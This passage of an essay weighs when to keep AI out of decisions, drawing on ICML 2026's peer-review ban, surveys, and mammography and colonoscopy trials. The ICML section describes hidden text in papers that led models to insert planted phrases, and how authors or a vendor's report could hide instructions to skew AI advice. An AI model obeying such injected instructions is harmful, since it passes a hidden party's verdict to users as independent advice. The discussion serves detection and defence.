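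Lee seems to have been defending his own position, so it is hard to say that Gemini replaced his judgement. His political mistake was to present a chatbot's answer as a reason for others to agree with him, which would have drawn the same objection even if the answer had been right.

The opposition had an interest in making the president look foolish, and one episode can't show how voters in general feel. The backlash also gives leaders a reason to hide their use of chatbots. A leader who asks a chatbot the same question in private and repeats the answer as his own will escape criticism, and the public will know less about how he reached his view.

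### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

The main argument for keeping AI out of a decision is that its advice might be wrong or slanted. Some people would want to keep AI out even if its advice were accurate and impartial.

One reason is that people have to live with the result. In Global Dialogues, a regular international exercise run by the Collective Intelligence Project, participants voted on explanations that others had offered. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should make the decision because they are the ones affected, while the AI "is not affected at all". A legislator who votes to let AI agents handle welfare claims may one day have a claim of her own, and her constituents can vote her out, while the model that drafted her speech faces no comparable consequences.

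Another reason is that deliberating gives people practice. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, argues that an assembly does more than produce recommendations. Its members also practise reasoning, listening, tolerating conflict and imagining alternatives, which the paper likens to muscles that weaken without use. The argument is mainly about citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and try to agree on what to do, but Calo similarly fears that lawmakers who depend on AI will never learn to write laws.

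This argument doesn't lead to a complete ban, and Chwalisz and colleagues don't propose one. They distinguish AI that replaces a capacity from AI that strengthens it. A model that weighs competing views does the members' reasoning for them, while one that turns a dense information pack into a podcast or translates a member's speech leaves the reasoning to them. The paper gives the example of feeding a transcript to a model and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said", which practitioners compare to a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own work. But a rough summary that the members then revise together can be a useful start.

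Chwalisz and colleagues also hypothesize that decisions are more rigorous and legitimate when people exercise these capacities. If this is false, their argument still gives a reason to protect deliberation, but a legislature would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

Cox (2026), a legal scholar writing about judges, describes a general reply that defenders of AI make to arguments of this kind. In this dispute, "humanists" claim a right to a human decision, and "machinists" answer that most humanist principles support only a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The machinists argue that people who want careful reasons and fair treatment should take them from whichever source supplies more. Cox also questions the humanists' reliance on explanation, because human judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do.

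The machinists' reply is more convincing for a court that applies a settled rule than for a legislature, because a legislature often has to decide what counts as better. If one member cares most about the savings from automated benefit payments and another about the few claimants the system will wrongly cut off, a more accurate forecast won't settle their disagreement. Somebody has to choose between those priorities, and in a democracy voters can at least remove the people who chose badly.

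These reasons count most against letting AI vote, recommend an outcome or argue in a member's place, and much less against using it to find a document or translate a speech. They also apply less directly to a private company like the wholesaler, because its clerks did not elect the board. The clerks still have a good claim to be heard before the board gives their work to AI.

### Staff and lobbyists already write laws

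Coglianese points out that legislators often leave the drafting to their staff, and that lobbyists write bills that lawmakers adopt with little or no change. People may feel what he calls an "ick factor" about laws that a machine helped to write, but human drafters have biases and limits too, and AI might reduce their mistakes and prejudices. But he also warned that legislators who rely too much on AI may stop thinking problems through.

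His reply refutes the idea that a law is legitimate only if elected people wrote the words, but it is less effective against the argument from accountability. A senator can question an aide about a clause and fire the aide if the answer is bad, as The Washington Post notes in contrasting speechwriters with chatbots. The senator can also ask a lobbyist who the client is.

Yet a committee working on AI agents would still need technical help if it gave up its chatbots, and the companies that make the agents will gladly send lobbyists to provide it. The same commercial interest could then influence the committee through lobbyists instead of chatbots. To avoid this, the committee would need its own independent experts, and poorer legislatures may have none. In South Dakota, where state legislators have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation.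 Without it, she would either do less or depend more on whoever offered her a finished bill.

People familiar with the House's internal operations told the Post that it had adopted AI quickly, partly to keep pace with the executive branch's wide use of AI. One of them argued that Congress could not otherwise oversee the executive branch effectively. A legislature that adopted AI more slowly might depend on it less, but might also be less able to stop an agency that was handing decisions over to AI.

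### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in public decisions. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. The project says its survey is not nationally representative. With about 1,000 answers to a question, random error would be roughly three percentage points either way, but the choice of participants could distort the results by much more. People who earn money online may well be more comfortable with AI than other people in their countries.

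Even so, few of them wanted AI to decide for them. When the project asked how they would prefer to settle matters in their community, 3.7% chose to leave the decision to an AI and 8.4% to another person. Many more, 49.7%, preferred to decide themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. On spending local taxes, 47.8% preferred help from AI and 28.0% from a person.

Even when asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of participants said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. So for most participants, the risk of error was not the only objection to AI making laws. They were more comfortable with AI applying existing rules, and 33.0% would have preferred a quick answer from an AI doing that to a longer meeting in person.

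Some participants (36.6%) agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. That may reflect a low opinion of representatives as much as a high opinion of AI. Nearly half of the participants said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything.

None of these results concerned a legislature deciding how much authority to give AI, a decision in which the AI adviser or its maker has a stake. The wording of the popular option also assumes that the AI helps people understand the issues. Support might have been lower if respondents had been told that the AI came from a company whose products the decision would affect.

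## A conference that banned AI from some peer reviews, and how the ban held

Congress mostly relies on staff to report breaches of its AI rules, so nobody knows how common they are. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, banned AI from many of its peer reviews, in which researchers assess submitted papers and recommend whether to accept them. It set a trap for reviewers who broke the ban, and it published the results. The reviewers faced much the same temptation as the wholesaler's directors, since they had a long technical document, a deadline and a chatbot that could explain the document in seconds. Unlike the directors, they weren't deciding whether to give an AI system more authority.

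### Two policies at one conference

In 2025, ICML banned AI from reviewing altogether. That November, the organisers surveyed past reviewers about what to do next. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use AI. These figures are rough, since only 74 of the 500 people asked about a complete ban replied. About 40% of respondents said that losing AI help with their writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

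ICML had two policies. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, look up related research and polish their own writing, but not to summarise the paper, judge its strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

Authors could insist on Policy A, the ban, for their own papers or accept either policy. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned each of them one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Under the rules, reviewers who preferred Policy B could be assigned A, but nobody who strongly preferred B was, because enough others were willing to follow A. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors insisted on the ban for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Of the reviewers who stated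 a preference, 16.2% chose the ban and 49.9% were happy with either policy. Another 486 reviewers, who joined late, had to follow the ban without stating a preference.

ICML got these volunteers partly through a rule that authors who insisted on Policy A for their own papers had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed. This seems fair, but some people may have accepted the ban mainly to keep AI away from their own work. Still, ICML tested its ban mostly on people who had agreed to it, so a board that imposed a ban on reluctant directors might get worse compliance.

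### What the trap caught

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers detected AI use. They hid an instruction in each paper's file where a language model would read it but a person would not see it. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. If both appeared in a review, somebody had almost certainly given the paper to a model.

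The organisers found 795 reviews that used AI despite the ban, written by 506 reviewers. They deleted these reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. ICML requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had been nominated this way. The conference rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated.

With penalties this severe, false accusations would have been a serious problem. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write the right two by accident. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. A person also checked every match, in case a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

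Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method, explain in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that the phrases have to be random to protect people who happen to write like AI. A program that looks for prose typical of AI may wrongly flag such a person again and again. Random phrases avoid this because the organisers choose them without reference to anyone's style.

Programs that judge only the prose also have trouble enforcing rules that allow some AI use. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged none of the reviews that people had written unaided. Of the reviews that people had written and a model had only polished, it classified 3.1% as AI-written. At that rate, if everyone under Policy B had written their own reviews and used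 AI only to polish them, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 1,050 of the 34,000 reviews.

### How many people broke the ban

The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, which let reviewers give papers to a model. Among reviews under the ban, the rate was 1.5%. Between 4% and 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban were caught, a higher share than for reviews because most of them had used AI in only some of their reviews.

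These figures are minimums. The trap was designed for reviewers who gave a model the file and copied its answer into their review, and the organisers thought it might catch only the most careless. In their tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Suppose that a quarter of the reviews that broke the ban were careless in this way. The trap would then have caught about 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of them, and the true number would be

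795 / 0.2 ≈ 4,000,

or about 7.5% of the reviews under the ban.

The true number may be higher. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process had ended, and 165 of the 732 who said they were under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a model. The survey excluded people who had already been caught, and reviewers who had won awards for their work were overrepresented. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, an AI detector, which classified only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. Pangram's false alarm rate could be higher than it looked, because it may have been trained on the old human reviews that Saha and colleagues used to test it. It can also mistake AI-polished writing for AI-generated writing, but this matters less here because the ban prohibited both.

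The ban did reduce AI use, though. The organisers randomly assigned a policy to some of the reviewers who were happy with either. Pangram classified 48.2% of this group's reviews as human-written under the ban, compared with 35.4% under Policy B. In the survey, 61.7% of the non-users who explained their choice said they were complying with the policy. People who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload and lack of time, so a board that wants its directors to obey a ban should give them less reading or more time to do it.

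Even a fairly low rate of cheating is a problem for a small group. If each of the wholesaler's eight directors had a 22.5% chance of secretly using AI, the chance that all eight complied would be 0.775⁸, or 13%. A ban that people break in secret can also be worse in one respect than allowing AI openly, because a director who cheated might present the assistant's arguments as her own, and her colleagues wouldn't know to discount them.

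### Hidden text can also change a reviewer's advice

ICML's trap worked because language models often follow instructions they find in a document, even when the user didn't write them. ICML used this to get two harmless phrases into reviews, but a dishonest author could use it to ask for praise. A reviewer who relied on the model would then pass on the author's opinion as an independent one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors who hide instructions to manipulate reviews may have all their papers rejected.

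At the wholesaler, the vendor's test report could contain invisible text telling any AI system to say the payments agent is ready for release. Directors who gave the report to their AI assistants might all get the same skewed advice, and would be reassured that their summaries agreed. A director who read the report herself would be unaffected, which is a good reason to have at least one person read the original documents without AI, even if the board uses AI for everything else.

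The success rate of ICML's trap doesn't show how often such an attack would work, because a model might be more likely to ignore an instruction to change its verdict than a small request to include two odd phrases. Rao and colleagues also got models to follow hidden instructions in grant proposals, in up to 89% of reviews, so the weakness isn't limited to research papers. The wholesaler could test its own assistant by hiding a harmless request in an old board paper. If the assistant followed the request, the board would know not to trust it with a vendor's documents. Even if the assistant ignored it, a better disguised instruction might still work.

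### What reviewers lose without AI

ICML also tested whether the ban affected decisions. Among the papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to Policy A and left 15,191 under Policy B. The conference accepted 27.0% of the Policy A group and 26.5% of the Policy B group, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), which focuses mainly on models that draft whole reviews, had named inflated ratings as a risk of AI reviewing, but these results showed no sign of inflation.

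Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. The area chairs, senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this gap. When Kim and colleagues instead compared randomly assigned reviewers of the same papers, they found no difference in quality.

It would be easy to conclude that banning AI costs almost nothing. But the trial randomised the policy, and many people ignored it. If Pangram is right, the ban changed whether AI helped write only about 13 reviews in every 100. The difference between the groups is roughly

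effect of AI on a review × share of reviews in which the ban changed AI use.

For the 940 papers with reviews from both randomised groups, the average difference in score was close to zero, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 points either way. Dividing 0.07 by 0.13 gives a possible effect of about half a point on the six-point scale, which could easily decide whether a paper is accepted. The survey suggests that the ban changed far more people's behaviour, since 91.5% of reviewers under Policy B reported using a model, compared with 22.5% under the ban. Using the survey figures instead reduces the possible effect to about a tenth of a point.

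Policy B also prohibited asking AI to look for problems, which is probably the use that would matter most to a board. The trial therefore compared a ban with permission to use AI as a tutor and copy editor.

An earlier trial, at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), gave AI a larger role. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system the researchers built to comment on reviews after people had written them. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out where the paper already answered a reviewer's question, and flagged rude remarks. It could not suggest new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore it. The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's reviews for feedback.

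Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. But those cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result doesn't apply to everyone who received them. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had a higher acceptance rate (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The feedback seems to have made some reviews more useful to authors, but it's unclear from the trial whether it led to better decisions.

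The order of work in this trial would suit a board worried about anchoring. Directors could write down their own assessment first, then ask an assistant which of their objections were vague or already answered in the board papers. The assistant would not influence their first judgement, and they would still get some of its help.

A conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) went further and had AI write its own reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 papers received a clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human ones. The system wrote them all in less than a day for under $1 each. In a voluntary survey, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. Of the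 reviewers and senior members who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These are opinions, and people can be impressed by a criticism that is wrong. Planting errors in papers gives a firmer test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best found 71 and the worst 30. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar figure, 71.6%, for its strongest system. Neither result includes a count of false alarms, which could take up much of the time a reviewer saves. Human reviewers may do much worse, though. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 reviews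 found a flaw researchers had inserted.

Every system missed seven of Litvak's errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This should worry a board, because a slanted report is likely to mislead by leaving things out. The wholesaler's assistant might find a wrong total in the trial results but fail to notice that the vendor never tested forged invoices. A fraud investigator who knew what such a trial should include would be more likely to ask about them.

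So keeping AI out probably means missing some errors, even though ICML's decisions hardly changed. A trial at another conference, NeurIPS, should give more direct evidence. It randomly assigns volunteers to review each paper without AI, with open-ended AI help or with more structured AI help, and area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. The conference supplies the model and records every conversation with it, so the researchers won't have to rely on reviewers' accounts of how they used AI. But area chairs' opinions of the reviews don't measure how many errors the reviewers found.

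### What a sealed room can keep out

ICML's reviewers worked at home, where nobody could watch them. Other institutions use stricter methods. In an exam hall, candidates hand in their phones and an invigilator watches them write. Courts let most jurors go home at night and trust them to obey the judge, though in England and Wales a juror who researches the case can go to prison. In a few trials, the court sequesters the jury, keeping jurors in a hotel and controlling their calls and news. The jury in the O. J. Simpson murder trial lived this way for 265 days. Cardinals electing a pope give up their phones and newspapers and stay inside the Vatican until they finish. In May 2025, 133 cardinals did this for two days.

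A conference the size of ICML couldn't have its reviewers work in supervised rooms. If each review takes four hours, the 53,000 reviews under the ban would need 212,000 supervised hours. A company board is small enough to work this way, at least for one important vote.

How well a sealed room works depends on which of the four depths of insulation the board wants. It works well for keeping AI out of the meeting. If the directors do all their reading and voting in one day, exam-hall conditions are enough. A longer decision would need something closer to sequestration, because directors who go home can ask a chatbot about what they heard.

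A sealed room cannot keep out AI-written briefs, because the directors bring the board paper in with them. Courts partly address this problem by making witnesses give evidence in person and answer questions. The finance director could do the same instead of submitting a paper. She might have rehearsed with an AI assistant the night before, but she would have to defend her claims without it.

Evidence that AI has processed is harder to exclude, but a small board could exclude it for a sample. An auditor could draw 600 of the agent's trial payments at random and print the records. At three minutes each, eight directors could check them in under four hours and spend the afternoon discussing what they found. They would still have a good chance of missing a rare flaw, and the room would not make them better at recognising a forgery.

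Sequestering directors protects their decision only from influences that would otherwise reach them after they enter the room, so it can't remove views they formed with AI earlier. Courts can reject jurors who have read too much about a case, because that exposure is recent and specific enough to ask about. But few people could list the AI answers that have influenced their opinion of automation over several years. Cardinals also bring a lifetime of opinions into the conclave, and nobody expects them to set those opinions aside.

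### Whether a ban can last as AI spreads

Shortly before the submission deadline, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google AI tool, which commented on about 4,500 papers. Some reviewers under the ban were therefore probably reading papers that AI had helped to improve. This was good for the authors and didn't break any rule, but it means that AI probably still had some influence on what reviewers read, even when they followed the ban.

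AI could also affect decisions after the reviews were finished. ICML gave no specific guidance on using language models to its area chairs, who recommend which papers to accept. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 75 had used one, and about a fifth of the 160 had used one to combine the reviewers' opinions. So even when people wrote all of a paper's reviews themselves, a model could summarise them for the area chair. A board that bans AI for directors should check whether the company secretary plans to use it to write the minutes or summarise the directors' written comments.

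The exception for web search will also allow more AI use over time, even if ICML never changes its wording. It covers inadvertent use, which made sense when search engines mainly returned links, but now a reviewer can read an AI answer without intending to. A reviewer who searches for "weaknesses of this method" may get the kind of help the policy was meant to prevent, yet if ICML removed the exception, almost every reviewer would break the rules.

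A ban is therefore likely to remain practical only if it covers specific actions during a specific period. People can understand a rule against consulting a chatbot between receiving the papers and voting, and organizers can enforce it by supervising the room. A rule against letting AI influence the decision would be impractical because people can't tell whether they have obeyed it.

Boards that can't enforce even the narrower rule could require disclosure instead. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets people use AI but requires them to submit the assessment they first wrote themselves, along with their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can then compare the first version with the final one. Somebody could still have a model write the "original", which ICLR treats as misrepresentation but may struggle to prove. The wholesaler could prevent that by having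 its directors write their first assessments by hand in the sealed room and use their assistants only afterwards. If a director then changed her mind, the chair could ask which new fact or argument had persuaded her.

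## Cancer screening with and without AI

Breast screening gives one of the best available measurements of what people miss when they work without AI. Cancers that radiologists overlook are often found within a couple of years, so the misses can be at least partly counted. ICML, by contrast, couldn't count the wrong decisions that its ban caused or prevented, because nobody can say for certain which papers it should have accepted.

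### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without AI. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists, then helped them find suspicious areas.

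The radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs without it. That is 67 more per 1,000 cancers, though the true difference could be anywhere from under 10 to about 125. The range is wide because fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer.

The radiologists using AI found the extra cancers without raising more false alarms. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women got a false alarm. AI also reduced the reading workload by 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis. If every mammogram in the AI group had either one reading or two, about 88% must have had only one. A programme that banned AI would need about 1.8 times as many readings and would probably find fewer cancers.

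The figure of 67 should be interpreted with care, though. Per 1,000 women screened, radiologists found 6.4 cancers with AI and 5.0 without it. Another 1.55 with AI and 1.76 without it were found after screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The 80.5% is 6.4 divided by 6.4 + 1.55.) So AI led to 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer found afterwards, which suggests that most of the extra cancers would have stayed hidden for the whole follow-up period. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may have saved lives, but others might never have harmed anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, which is finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

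The benefit also depends on the software's role. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares the Swedish trial with two other studies. In one, replacing one of two radiologists with AI left the number of cancers found about the same. In the other, in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads alone, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. The review calculates an average across all three but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

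### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

Keeping AI out of a decision may do more harm once people are used to having it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among doctors who examine the large bowel with a camera. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer.

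Four Polish clinics introduced software in late 2021 that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

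Before they had the AI software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they got it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on the days they worked without it. That is 60 fewer patients in every 1,000, with a 95% interval of 16 to 105. On the days with AI the rate was 25.3%, which was still no better than before they had the software.

If this decline was real, other trials may overstate the benefit of AI. In the later months, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, but part of that gap would have come from doctors getting worse without AI. Trials that compare whole hospitals are less exposed to this problem. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes one that covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American health system for military veterans. Detection rose by 4 percentage points at the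 sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't.

### Did AI cause the decline?

The slight fall at the American sites without AI shows that detection rates also change for other reasons. One obvious possible reason in Poland is that the country suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The doctors may have been seeing different patients, or hurrying. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the decline remained, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap, because the time spent inspecting the bowel can strongly affect what a doctor finds.

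The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, about 12 points. It may have had an unusually good three months before it got the software. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at about six per 100 examinations in both periods.

It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience lost a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that people who are used to AI support may become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

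A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were about as good at the end as at the start. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, since the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%.

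The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may therefore disappear once the AI is gone. Directors in an AI-free review would be more like the Polish doctors, because most would use an AI assistant the day before and the day after.

But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection among doctors at a Japanese centre who also alternated between working with and without AI for three years. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software. Ordinary learning over three years could also have hidden a loss of skill. Okumura's team says in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies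 of deskilling differ too much in their methods, periods and populations to allow definite conclusions, which seems right. The Polish result is a reason to check whether people who use AI get worse at working without it, but it doesn't establish that they do.

### Practising without AI

A company that relies on AI-free reviews should make that check on its own directors. If they use an assistant for every routine board paper, they will be out of practice when they read the most important ones alone. Their verdict may also carry extra weight because it is independent of AI, even if it has become less accurate.

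The wholesaler's board would be unlikely to notice a decline from its ordinary work, because it might vote on an AI system's authority only four times a year, whereas Budzyń and colleagues had 1,443 unaided examinations in which to look for a fall of six points. The board would need a test. An auditor could give the directors payment records with known faults to check without AI, and repeat the exercise with new records a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in the share of faults the directors catch, the board would need about 820 faulty records each time. With eight directors, that is roughly 100 records each, or five hours' work at three minutes a record. Mixing in sound records to hide the faulty ones would add to that time. A shorter exercise would detect only a large decline, but it would still give the directors practice.

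They need to practise more than checking records. For example, they could read an old proposal without AI, list the missing evidence, and compare their lists with the auditor's. If the problem is attention rather than skill, reminding them that no assistant will catch what they overlook may help more. Nobody has shown which of these works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

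*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. But not every old skill is worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they don't need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of the complications. A board can't assume that it will stop needing the skill to review without AI, because it holds AI-free reviews partly in case the AI itself is the problem.

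### When a person and an AI do worse together

Giving people an accurate AI doesn't make them equally accurate. An assistant reduced people's forecasting errors, but the comparison was with people who had a weaker assistant, not with the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people, AI, and the two together across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people had been better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better.

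A simple case shows how this happens. Suppose an AI judges 90% of invoices correctly and a clerk judges 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of invoices. The AI is right in 27 of those 34 cases and the clerk in 7. If the clerk settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will be right

63% + (34% × 0.5) = 80%

of the time, where 63% is the share on which both are right. That is better than the clerk alone and worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the clerk has to overrule it nearly four times as often when it is wrong as when it is right (27 / 7 ≈ 3.9). Few people could do that without some other source of information, such as a phone call to the supplier.

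Most of those experiments used systems much weaker than today's, but newer evidence shows a similar problem. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, concludes that AI helped doctors with well-defined detection tasks, such as finding growths, but not with open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis depends on one randomised trial, in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez also describes smaller studies in which wrong advice made doctors less accurate, even when they had been trained in how AI works. The review covers only a selection of studies, chosen by one person, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Better models may not solve the problem, because the clerk's corrections become more likely to do harm as the AI improves.

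The Swedish trial may have avoided some of this difficulty in how it divided the work. Its software pointed out suspicious areas and also determined how many people should look at each image. The wholesaler could similarly have people check a sample of trial payments and use its assistant to choose which of those need a second checker.

### How a board's decision differs from a scan

The 67 extra cancers per 1,000 don't justify expecting a similar benefit from AI advice in a boardroom. Mammography software has no stake in whether a particular scan is clear. Its maker wants to sell it but gains nothing from any one woman's result. The wholesaler's assistant, or the company behind it, may well have a stake in the board's vote.

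Screening also repeats the same task many thousands of times, which let Gommers and colleagues tell a real improvement from luck. The board will vote once on this agent, and by the time it considers another, the technology and the methods of fraud will have changed.

Both kinds of mistake can come to light in screening. Further tests clear a woman whom the radiologists recalled unnecessarily, and a missed cancer often causes symptoms. A board that refuses a sound agent gets no similar evidence that it was wrong. Even hospitals can overlook errors if nobody checks for them. Sánchez describes a model already in use to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

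The closest medical equivalent to the board's vote is a health service's decision about whether software may replace one of two radiologists. The Swedish researchers gathered evidence for that decision by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI and counting cancers, so the result did not depend on the software's evaluation of its own performance. The wholesaler could count wrong payments in much the same way, but it couldn't count losses from a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

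## Two committees, one with AI and one without

A board will probably miss things if it bans AI, but if it uses AI, the advice it gets may be slanted. To keep the help and still check it, the board can try having a second committee consider the same question without AI. If the AI's advice is slanted, the two committees should disagree more often.

### How the two committees would work

At the wholesaler, the eight directors would use their assistants as usual, and three retired finance managers and an auditor would form the second committee. Both groups would get the same board paper and trial records, and both could question the finance director. Otherwise they might disagree only because they had read different files.

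An AI assistant helped write the board paper, and a model graded the trial. If both committees get this same evidence and trust the paper, one slanted paragraph can mislead them both. The committee without AI should therefore start from the raw records, for example by checking a random sample of 600 payments by hand, and should share the sample with the directors.

The two groups then work separately, with no shared members, and the directors' staff don't brief the other committee. Its members agree not to consult a chatbot, although some ICML reviewers broke a similar promise. Each group writes down its verdict, its reasons and its estimate of the chance of a serious weakness. The company secretary collects both documents before either group sees the other's. The estimates are useful even when the verdicts match, because if both committees approve but one estimates a 1% chance and the other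 5%, they have read the evidence very differently.

The groups then meet for the first time. They can question each other and revise their verdicts, but the originals stay on file so that anyone can later see who changed their minds and why.

The board should choose its rule for disagreements before either group starts work. If it waits, people will argue for whichever rule gives the verdict they want. The board could require approval from both groups or accept approval from either. It could also have a new judge break ties, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). Or the wholesaler could treat a disagreement as a reason to learn more, for example by letting the agent pay up to £2,000 instead of £20,000 for three months while the auditor looks into the disputed point.

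### A cheaper version with one group

A company that can't find four more qualified people could, with little extra effort, have the same directors vote twice, once before consulting their AI assistants and once after.

Experiments with shoppers suggest that it matters whether people see AI output first. In *First Impressions*, AI summaries affected people's ratings more when shown before the customer reviews than after them. The reviews had about the same effect in either position.

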